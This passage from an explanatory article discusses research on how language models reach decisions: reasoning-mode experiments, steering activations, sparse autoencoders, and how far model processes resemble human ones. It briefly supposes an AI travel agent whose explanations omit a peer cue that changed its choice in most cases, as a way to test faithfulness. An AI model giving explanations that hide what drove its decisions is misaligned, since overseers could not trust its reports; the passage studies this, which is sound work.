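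Sauter and Schirmer repeated their experiment with written reasoning turned on in GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B. The shift changed by less than 1.5 percentage points in five of six comparisons. The exception was Qwen3-8B's response to consequences, which fell from 17.5 to 11.6 points. We would expect little change if the reasoning mostly defends a judgment the model has already reached, as Haidt thinks people's reasoning does, or if the reasoning takes the same considerations into account as the quick answer.

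A more direct test would be to change a cue and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Suppose that reversing what most peers did changes the travel agent's choice in 60 cases out of 100, but the agent mentions its peers in only 6 of those 60. In the other 54, its explanation omits a cue that changed its choice.

### Closed models, unfamiliar features and human minds

These methods require access to a model's activations, which the developers of the most capable models don't release. Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models but steered only one, which has 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The largest model that Liga and colleagues studied has 14 billion parameters, and larger models may work differently.

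A model's features also may not match the concepts researchers look for. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined their heuristics by patterns people can recognize. Sun and Zhang found that steering a model away from altruism had weak effects, and at high strengths made it offer more money in two games. Selfishness may therefore not be the opposite of altruism inside the model. The sparse autoencoders in Liga and colleagues' study described whole prompts fairly well but captured little of the difference between better and worse versions of a phrase. A search for a "what my peers did" feature could fail in the same way, even in a model that copies its peers.

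Inferring a person's process from a model's is even harder. Take-the-best includes a rule for when a person stops looking for information, but a model given all the information in a single prompt processes all of it before answering. Llama 3 and a schoolchild can both work out that 226 − 68 is 158, but the child subtracts column by column, while the model combines partial information from many neurons.
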